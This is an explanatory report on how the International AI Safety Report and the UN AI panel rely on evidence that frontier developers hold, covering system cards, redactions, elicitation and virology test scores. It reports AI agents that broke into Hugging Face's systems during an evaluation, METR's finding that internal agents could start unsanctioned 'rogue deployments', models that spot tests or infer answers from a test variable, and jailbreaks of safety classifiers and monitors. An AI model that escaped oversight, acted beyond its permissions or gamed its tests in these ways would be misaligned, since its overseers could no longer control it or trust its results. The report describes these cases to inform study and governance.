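# How international AI assessments depend on evidence held by private developers

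## How international AI assessments gather evidence

An international AI assessment is a report in which experts from many countries summarise for governments what researchers know about AI. Two such assessments are the most influential in 2026. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025.

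Both work like the bodies that assess climate change for governments. Their experts review published research rather than doing their own, judge how far to trust it and report where specialists agree. This approach works less well for AI. Climate scientists mostly work for universities and public agencies and publish their measurements, but much of the evidence about the strongest AI models comes from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (models that can write, program, analyse data and do many other tasks). The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their models before release and monitor how customers use them afterwards, and they mostly decide what the public learns about both.

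### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit, the British hosts announced that they had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a report on the most advanced AI. The founding statement, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), set out that the experts would summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material", and that they would not recommend policies. An interim version was published in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the notice page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

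A team of just over 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published in February 2026. Their listed employers are mostly universities, research institutes and think tanks, and none is a frontier developer. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. The list of industry reviewers includes 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It includes no major Chinese developer, although the report's examples of language systems include models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

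So the companies read what the experts planned to write about them. They could comment, but the writing team had full discretion over the text, including which comments to adopt. This is probably good for accuracy, since company staff can catch mistakes that nobody outside would notice. It does little for completeness, because a reviewer who knows from unpublished tests that a passage is out of date has no stated duty to mention it, and a writer who hears of such tests still needs something to cite.

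The second edition of the International AI Safety Report has roughly 1,450 references and marks those from for-profit AI companies with an asterisk. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, so the report leaves out anything unpublished by then, however important, and everything about later models.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's remit excludes military AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not be members. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest throughout their terms. They must give the Assembly one summary report a year, and can add shorter thematic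 briefs when they think an issue calls for one.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and finished its *Preliminary Report* (2026) about three months later, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report, released on 1 July, covers far more subjects than Bengio's report, including farming, schooling and children's rights, but gives each one less space. On the report's web page, the panel promises its next annual report in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027.

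The two assessments are not independent of each other. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Two more members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report, and the panel cites the report repeatedly. Where the two assessments agree, it may be because they rely on the same few sources.

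Most of the argument over the UN panel's independence has concerned governments. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a body needs both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence, and declines if it loses that balance. Under the panel's rules, members promise to accept no instructions from any government or other source, and UN officials have no right to review or approve the findings. These rules protect members' judgement of the evidence but don't affect which evidence they receive.

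### What the founding texts allow

Neither body has any power to test a model or to demand a document, and neither has a procedure for receiving secrets.

The General Assembly asked its panel for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the Bletchley statement gave Bengio's team much the same task. Neither text provides a laboratory, a computing budget or access to unreleased models for testing. Individual experts can run experiments at their own universities and publish the results, which the panel can then cite, but they would have only the same access as any other academic.

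Neither the UN panel nor the *International AI Safety Report* can compel anyone to provide evidence. Resolution 79/325 imposes duties on candidates for the panel and on UN officials, but it calls only for support from the private sector, including voluntary donations that the UN must make public. The donors so far are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The resolution does not address information held by companies, and a General Assembly resolution could not bind a company in any case. The *International AI Safety Report* has even less legal authority, since it is based on a summit statement and a set of procedures rather than a treaty or statute.

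The texts governing these assessments mostly don't address confidential information. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally, so a company's employee could tell a member something in confidence. However, the resolution has no rules for storing such information, protecting it or using it in a published finding. The procedures for Bengio's first report place more emphasis on openness. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) requires the writers to be transparent about their sources and to follow an open and publicly known process. The only exception is for governments' own confidentiality and security classification, not for trade secrets. A test result that a company shares on condition of silence is therefore nearly useless to the writers. It might lead them to word a claim more cautiously, but they cannot show it to readers who want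 to check it. Some researchers have proposed giving an international panel confidential access to company records, which would need new rules on handling and using confidential evidence.

Because the field moves quickly, the same procedures allow the writers to use sources that have not been peer-reviewed, provided the quality is high. The writers could hardly discuss the newest models without this rule, but it also lets them use documents that companies write about their own products alongside academic papers.

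The secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* sits partly in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models itself. The UK government launched the institute at the Bletchley summit, under the name AI Safety Institute, to give the public sector its own capacity for safety testing. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The people who organise the report therefore share an employer with people who test frontier models, but the secretariat's role is administrative, and nothing in the published procedures entitles the report's writers to see what the institute's testers have learned in confidence. UK government (2025) describes this arrangement as temporary, until the participating countries agree on a long-term international host for the secretariat.

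### What the developers hold

Frontier developers produce several kinds of evidence about their models. The most important for these assessments is the internal evaluation, a test of a model's abilities or behaviour that the developer runs itself. Staff might ask a model to find and exploit flaws in a practice computer network, or to guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure, and then count how often it succeeds. When the company releases the model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests, the risks they indicate and the safeguards the company has added. Developers also hold records of how people use their models. Some of what Bengio and colleagues reported about criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks came from AI companies' own security analyses.

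The UN panel wrote in its preliminary report that only developers have a full view of the systems they build, and that they also largely design the safety tests. Laws require some disclosures, but beyond those, government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, for which independent assessment is standard, and concluded that assurance about AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

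This finding is an expert judgement. The panel does not estimate how much information developers share or withhold, which would have been difficult because nobody outside the companies knows how much exists. It cites the *International AI Safety Report* as its source, so the two reports are not independent evidence for the finding. The finding is still hard to dispute. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and companies in most industries do so when the law allows. The finding also concerns government experts, who are better placed to get this information than almost any other outsiders. An international panel that relies on published work has less access than they do.

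In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that plan and act on a computer with little supervision. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, which it announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In the panel's view, the agents had a goal their developer did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

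In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model. They also complained that the panel itself is opaque. The first objection seems a little strong, given that the panel named neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Settling the dispute would require knowing what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI had isolated the test and what its staff noticed at the time. The best records of these originated at OpenAI, and the panel had no right to inspect them.

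### The evidence dilemma

Both assessments start from what they call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act on limited evidence may lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, it may come too late to help, because AI develops faster than researchers can study its effects.

One study cited by the UN panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, a system built a year after an assessment's cut-off date would handle tasks roughly three to eight times as long as any the assessment describes.

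Part of the delay, however, has little to do with the pace of science. The UN panel lists six obstacles to measuring AI, most of them technical. For instance, models memorise the answers to public tests, and some can detect when they are being tested. The first obstacle on the list, the imbalance of information between companies and society, is the one that a company's decision or a law could ease without any scientific advance. A developer has the result of an internal evaluation as soon as it runs the test, but others can use that result as evidence only if and when the developer publishes it.

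### From the company to the assessment

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Staff at an AI company design an evaluation, run it and debate what the scores mean. The company then decides which results outsiders will see and in how much detail, and publishes them, usually in a system card on the day the model is released. Assessment writers find the document, compare it with what academics and state testing institutes have published on the same question, then cite and summarise it. By the time the evidence reaches a government minister, a large set of test runs, with prompts, scores and failed attempts, has been reduced to two lines in a list of key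 developments.

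## What developers know and the public does not

Besides the test runs behind a system card, a frontier developer knows what it trained its models on, how its own staff use them, what customers ask of them and what has gone wrong. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues argued that even if researchers could explain how AI models work, policymakers would still lack facts that developers have about training data, safety problems during development and internal evaluations.

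Universities and public laboratories cannot make up for this, because they build few of the models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, a figure it took from Stanford University's AI Index. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model can count as notable for top benchmark results, but also for having more than 1,000 citations, over a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. The count therefore includes many models well behind the strongest ones, and the private share of the strongest is probably even higher. The figure indicates who makes the decisions, and the panel says that choices about training data, safeguards and release mostly "sit inside private firms". It doesn't measure secrecy, since some of these companies let anyone download their models.

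Eight kinds of private evidence matter most for an international assessment. For each, the table gives a question it would help answer and the best publicly available substitute.

| Private evidence | Question it would help to answer | Best public substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and computing power | Where do a model's abilities come from, and how fast will they grow? | Outside estimates; a few fully open research models |
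| Internal evaluations, including failed and unreported runs | What can the strongest models do? | System cards; public benchmarks |
| Versions without safeguards | What could a criminal do if the safeguards failed? | Attacks on the public version; altered open-weight models |
| Models used only inside the company | How far ahead of public models is the real frontier? | The latest public model |
| Records of customer use | Whom does AI help or harm, and how? | Surveys, experiments, company summaries |
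| Incidents and near misses | How often do things go wrong, and why? | Independent incident databases |
| Safeguard failure rates | How much do safeguards reduce risk? | Published attacks; rewards for finding flaws |
| Effect of AI on the company's own research | Is AI progress about to speed up? | Benchmarks; figures that companies choose to publish |

### Training data and computing power

Developers know which texts, images and code they used to train a model, what they filtered out and how much computing power the training took. The choice of data directly affects risk. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. If an assessment's writers knew which developers had done this, and how thoroughly, they could infer something about what a model knows, whereas a refusal test covers only how it answers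 particular prompts.

Outsiders cannot rebuild a leading model to find out what its developer knows, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A few groups publish their whole development process, including the data, but the UN panel describes this as rare. Findings from these models also may not apply to much larger ones.

Outsiders rely on estimates of developers' computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates what well-known models cost to train, and Bengio and colleagues reproduce its figures alongside a finding that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Such estimates are good enough to show a trend over several years, but much worse for the present, because a company can move computing power from serving customers to research without outsiders noticing. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose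 About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to report the share of computing power that goes to internal models, since a shift in that share can indicate how fast a company is automating its research. Companies now publish less detail than this. In a 2026 example from the same paper, OpenAI described its mini and nano models as "smaller" and "faster" variants of its flagship.

### Internal evaluations

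An evaluation produces far more than the score in a system card. The developer has every run, including those where the software broke, staff used a weak prompt, or nobody trusted the result. These runs matter because a score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to perform as well as it can. A 30% success rate on a dangerous task would be fairly reassuring if it were the best result from fifty set-ups, but worrying if it came from a first attempt.

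Published documents seldom show which it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. (Bengio is one of the paper's 48 authors, so its agreement with the *International AI Safety Report* is not independent support.) Outsiders can run public benchmarks on released models, but the UN panel points out that models now get almost everything right on a growing number of these tests, which then can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

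Companies can choose to publish more than a headline score. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, while the model was still unreleased, and described a large jump in its hacking ability. Readers of such a document still cannot tell which runs the company left out.

### Models the public cannot use

The model that customers use through a website refuses many requests. The developer's own researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Tests on such a version measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. An assessment needs that measurement because users sometimes get around safeguards, and anyone who stole the model could train them away.

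Outside researchers have two poor ways to estimate what a developer's model can do without its safeguards. They can try to trick the public version into answering, but if they fail, they can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or they weren't skilled enough to draw it out. Or they can take an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and remove its safeguards with further training. The result is clearer, but it applies to a different model. Brundage and colleagues noted that, as of January 2026, some developers were also giving certain customers systems with fewer guardrails. Tests of the public version may therefore miss some systems in use outside the company.

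Some models have no public version, or none yet. Bengio and colleagues state that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI staff appear to have worked with Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before their release, and a company may never release a model it uses internally.

This matters because internal use can cause harm before a model is released. An internal research system may be able to run code on the company's servers or change its production systems, which a public chatbot cannot do. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model with unintended goals, or one under an attacker's control, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of later models. Anthropic disclosed that staff had used Mythos Preview widely during the later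 stages of its development, after 24 hours of testing for unwanted behaviour. An assessment that treated the best public model of that time as the frontier would have missed Mythos Preview.

System cards are a weak remedy because developers usually publish them when they release a model. The cards include little about ongoing research that no particular product depends on, and a model the developer never releases may have no card.

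The best outside view so far came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information on how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. Outsiders probably could not have reached that conclusion from public products alone. However, any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it, and METR admits that it held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important to its conclusions.

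### Records of customer use

Developers hold records of what people ask their models to do, how long conversations last, which users return every day and which users have been banned. These records are relevant to nearly every social question in an assessment, from jobs and schooling to emotional dependence on chatbots. Bengio and colleagues report that limited access to such data prevents independent researchers from evaluating how chatbots and AI companions affect users in practice.

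Two studies in their report indicate that benchmarks can miss serious errors. In one, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. The other study used a sample of a kind that few researchers outside the companies ever get, more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting. It found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models that had done well on benchmarks.

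Surveys help show how many people use AI and what they say they use it for, but people forget, and those in the worst trouble are probably the least likely to reply. Some developers publish anonymous totals. The UN panel cites the example of Clio, an Anthropic tool for analysing usage without exposing individual users, but adds that developers have no common standard for such analysis. Each company can therefore choose its own categories, and nobody can add the results together. The panel's July 2026 report shows how this limits an assessment when it states that one in four chatbot conversations "reportedly" concern health or wellness.

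For open-weight models the problem is different. People run them on their own machines, so the developer has no records to disclose.

### Incidents and safeguard failures

The incidents most relevant to an assessment include an agent cheating on its task in an extreme way, trying to copy itself out of the company's systems, or starting work that nobody approved. If staff catch the agent in time, nobody outside the company has any reason to know, because a near miss on the developer's own servers has no outside victim. It is hard to keep an incident private when it does harm an outsider, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026.

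The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain public databases of AI incidents. These can contain only what outsiders have noticed or a company has announced. They are useful catalogues of what can go wrong, but researchers cannot use them to calculate how often it does, because they have no full count of incidents or of the occasions on which one could have happened. Bengio and colleagues cite the lack of incident reporting as one reason researchers cannot judge how well companies' risk management works.

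Developers also know more than the public about how well their safeguards work. A developer knows how many requests its filters blocked, and can estimate from its own tests how many harmful ones got through. It can only estimate the second number because a filter doesn't record what it fails to recognise. Outside researchers publish successful attacks, and some companies pay people who report flaws. Each attack is valuable proof that a failure is possible, but provides little evidence of how often failures happen among millions of ordinary users.

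Testers find more when they can see how the safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content. According to the companies' accounts from 2025, the testers found several ways past the classifiers, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies then strengthened the safeguards. In 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Neither exercise measured how often the safeguards fail in everyday use, so the figure that would be most useful to an assessment remained unpublished or unknown.

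### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly accelerate dramatically before 2030 if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. AI developers hold nearly all the evidence on whether this is happening. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues observed that the existing data are mostly benchmarks, which may not reflect how much real research companies have automated. They proposed that companies track other measures, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the research.

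OpenAI has begun to publish figures of this kind. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said its researchers were producing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to lag behind these measures. A second instalment in November added measures such as the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour. Publishing these figures is better than publishing nothing, but OpenAI chose what to measure, and readers cannot check the figures against the underlying records.

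Staff from METR, an outside organization, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let them interview about fifteen employees and review internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

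The public received this conclusion without most of the evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An international assessment can cite the factor of two, but its writers cannot examine how METR weighed the evidence. They might well have weighed it differently, since METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The published figures vary a good deal with the method. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but that METR got only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

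The same episode allows a rare comparison between a public document and its private original. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public statement therefore matched the company's best guess but omitted how close that guess was to two. METR, which read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

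### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private, but each reason covers less than companies tend to withhold.

Trade secrecy is the broadest reason for withholding information. A competitor could learn a lot from a company's training data or research methods, and a sudden shift in how the company uses its computers might reveal a new model long before release. The public also has an interest in this secrecy. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and Charnock and colleagues worry that companies might race harder if they saw a rival devote more computing power to internal research. Still, Anthropic let METR publish the overall estimate, which suggests that the argument applies better to methods than to totals. It hardly applies to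 counts of incidents or safeguard failures, because a rival would learn little from those about how to build a better model. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep training data secret, but point out that this secrecy can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

Users' privacy is a strong reason not to publish conversations, which can contain medical histories, confessions and other people's names. It is a much weaker reason to withhold totals if the groups counted are large enough to hide individuals. It does not justify withholding information about training costs, most internal evaluations or what a model did on the company's own servers.

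When judging the security risk of disclosure, it helps to separate a safeguard's design from its performance. An attacker who knew exactly how a company monitors its agents, or which prompts get past its filters, could use that knowledge immediately. Charnock and colleagues contrast such details with the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which a company can generally describe without exposing a specific weakness. Disclosing an overall failure rate seems closer to describing training methods, though a very high rate might attract attackers. A company also has less reason to keep a flaw secret after fixing it.

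Some details are dangerous no matter who has them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use AI to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Few people would want a system card to include the full questions and answers from a biological weapons test. But readers need to know the number of runs, the testers' qualifications and the amount of elicitation to interpret the score, and these details would rarely help anyone make a weapon.

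Companies also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to resist disclosing weak safeguards, or agents that work for long periods with little supervision. Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, but a company that must publish whatever it finds may decide not to look very hard. Partly for this reason, Charnock and colleagues propose short public summaries, with the sensitive details going to regulators and trusted evaluators. Companies in other industries already show their secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under strict agreements, so a good reason to withhold evidence from the public may not justify withholding it from every outsider.

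## How test results and incidents become public documents

A published test score depends on many decisions inside a company, including which tests to run, what score would be worrying, and what to leave out of the system card. Incidents go through a similar process, except that somebody must first decide that an event was an incident.

### The decisions behind a score

Developers often replace their tests, mostly for the good reason that models soon score near the maximum. Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that tests meant to challenge models for years now last only months. OpenAI retired two cyber tests for this reason in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. It also retired two of its three tests of advanced biological design, reporting their results one last time. In one of these,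 a variable name in the test software contained "single_true", from which some versions of the model worked out how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this. But retiring a test also ends a series of comparable scores, which an assessment needs to describe a trend.

Uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help, are slow and expensive, so developers may be tempted to skip them. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on two such trials in biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, lists uplift trials among its methods but has no separate biology results from one. Anthropic explains that it may omit such work for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its view of the risk. It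 does not say whether it omitted a trial for these models.

Elicitation varies greatly within a single card. When OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could break into real software, the model had web access, up to 64 subagents and more than a day to work. OpenAI gives much less detail about its biology question sets. It says that it tried various prompts and supporting software "where relevant", and that all its scores are lower bounds on what the model could do.

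Scores also depend on which version of the model the staff test. Anthropic's biology red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous help, mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed. Some automated scores came from that version too, although the card's summary of findings states that all evaluations there used the final one. The text on the virology test does not identify which version was scored. Anthropic also suspects that the earlier version had worse scientific judgement than the released model. Poor judgement was one of Anthropic's reasons for ruling out the higher of its two biological risk levels, so the company says it is a little less confident in that conclusion.

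Companies also choose their own thresholds. On the same virology test, Anthropic considers a score notable from 22.1%, the average for human experts, while OpenAI uses 31%, a level that roughly the top fifth of experts reach. Both companies' September models scored above 55%, so the difference had no effect, but a model that scored 27% would have met only Anthropic's threshold. For its newest biology tests, OpenAI set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing them was difficult.

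Conclusions can reach the public well before the evidence does. On 10 August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the company's top risk level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defined that level and promised more details in the system card at launch. The launch came more than three weeks after the first news.

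OpenAI then kept revising the card. By the end of September, it had corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, updated some of its alignment tests and removed a comparison chart that it thought confusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 needed corrections within two days of publication. Both companies published change logs, which is good practice, but an assessment that cites a card without recording the version may cite a number that is no longer in the current version.

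### One virology score

The Virology Capabilities Test is a good example because an outside body wrote it and both companies use it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, of which 322 remained after review and trials on non-experts. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image. In the version OpenAI used, four to ten statements follow, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one.

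OpenAI reported that Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct. The table shows how much of this result a reader can check.

| Element | What OpenAI published | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Their number, authors and format | Partly: SecureBio gives the set to suitable organisations on request |
| Pass mark | 31%, based on 36 virologists | Yes, against SecureBio's published results |
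| Model version | The model's name; refusals still active | No, unless the tested version is still available |
| Refusals | Scores with and without them | The arithmetic, but not which answers OpenAI classed as refusals |
| Prompts, tools and number of runs | A general statement covering all tests | No |
| Outside result | SecureBio's score of 57.8% | Partly: SecureBio used a pre-release version and left out refused questions |
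| Link to the risk level | Three of four tests above their pass marks | The count, but not whether such scores mean that a novice could do harm |

Readers can work out some of the missing details. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 322, so both must be averages over several runs. Five runs would fit both figures. The gap between the scores implies that Astra refused about 24 questions per run. Excluding those questions, as SecureBio did, would make OpenAI's result about 60%, a little above SecureBio's 57.8%. The two results agree fairly well, so the outside check makes OpenAI's number believable for this test.

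Refusals mattered more on another of the four tests, a set of 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons. Astra scored 63.33% against a pass mark of 80%, but 90% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI published both scores, treats the higher one as a cautious upper bound, and counts the result as a pass. An assessment that quoted only the lower score would report that the model failed.

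Even a reader who could verify every score would have to rely on OpenAI's judgement about what the scores imply about danger. The company treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but calls this a precaution that laboratory trials with people might overturn. It also thinks two of the four tests may now be too easy to be useful.

Small changes to a test can also change which model scores higher. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems right, but an outsider who had seen only one set of scores could easily have mistaken the gap for a real difference between the models.

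### Studies that grade the cards

The most detailed proposal for reporting such tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the developer built and graded the test, elicitation (efforts to bring out the model's full capabilities), the model's results, the comparison with human performance and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are basic, such as reporting the number of questions. Others are more demanding, such as stating in advance what result would change the developer's conclusion and reporting how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

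Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them graded independently before all three settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to comment. The three researchers had helped write the checklist, so they were not neutral about its value, but they published their reasons for each grade.

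| Report | Criteria at least partly met by its best-documented test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each developer could improve a lot by copying the others. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or an example of a result that would have proved its conclusion wrong. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, and Reed and colleagues left out some companies that had published too little to grade, so the industry as a whole probably did worse. All three reports came out before the checklist, so the scores measure what developers did unprompted, not their compliance with a standard.

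Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how an omission can mislead. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the human scores on the virology test came from a harder format. OpenAI used an easier form of the virology test with a single correct answer, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader of its report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. On the harder form that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI used the harder form for Astra, but its description of the test still includes no sample question and little about elicitation.

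Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, covered far more models in much less depth. Their system scored documentation for 50 models on 23 topics, for under $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest gaps concerned deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety. High marks for documentation do not imply good safety practice. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade seven months later. A score based on topics probably also rewards a company for mentioning a test, even if it says too little for anyone to judge the result. One developer's entry in an earlier comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), records expert-designed tests for weapons risks but no quantitative results.

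Other researchers want to replace or extend the model card. *EvalCards* (2025) argues that the original 2019 format does not tie each claimed ability to a particular benchmark, prompt and scoring method, and has no dedicated place for safety tests. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe adoption of model and system cards as uneven. A better format would help mainly with the companies that already publish. It would not improve bad tests, since a developer could describe a worthless test perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their checklist measures only the quality of reporting.

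### Why developers leave things out

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for unfixed software flaws, and few security researchers would object to secrecy in such cases. When Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, OpenAI withheld the products' names and the attack methods because the makers might not have fixed the flaws yet.

Without the withheld details, readers cannot tell whether two results in the card conflict. OpenAI's experts reported that Astra broke into the official release of the browser after about 41 hours of work, including 29 on a less protected version. Irregular, an outside testing laboratory, reported that the model never succeeded against a fully hardened target, meaning software with strong protections against attack. The results could both be true if the two teams used different targets or meant different things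 by "hardened". The difference matters because OpenAI's definition of its Critical level depends on attacks against hardened systems.

To get around this problem, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and print that body's statement in the card. OpenAI has done part of this by showing its biological attack scenarios to selected outsiders for comment.

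Developers also keep test questions private so that future models cannot learn the answers from the internet. Reed and colleagues agree with the aim but point out that one sample question would give little away. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions as covering knowledge of biological weapons. Readers could not tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

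One argument for keeping these documents short is that, as McCaslin and colleagues note, staff produce them on aggressive commercial schedules, often with several teams working under intense pressure. Another is that readers skip parts of long documents. Anthropic's September card runs to more than 200 pages, and even a blogger who reads each new card admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* to glossing over whatever has not changed much.

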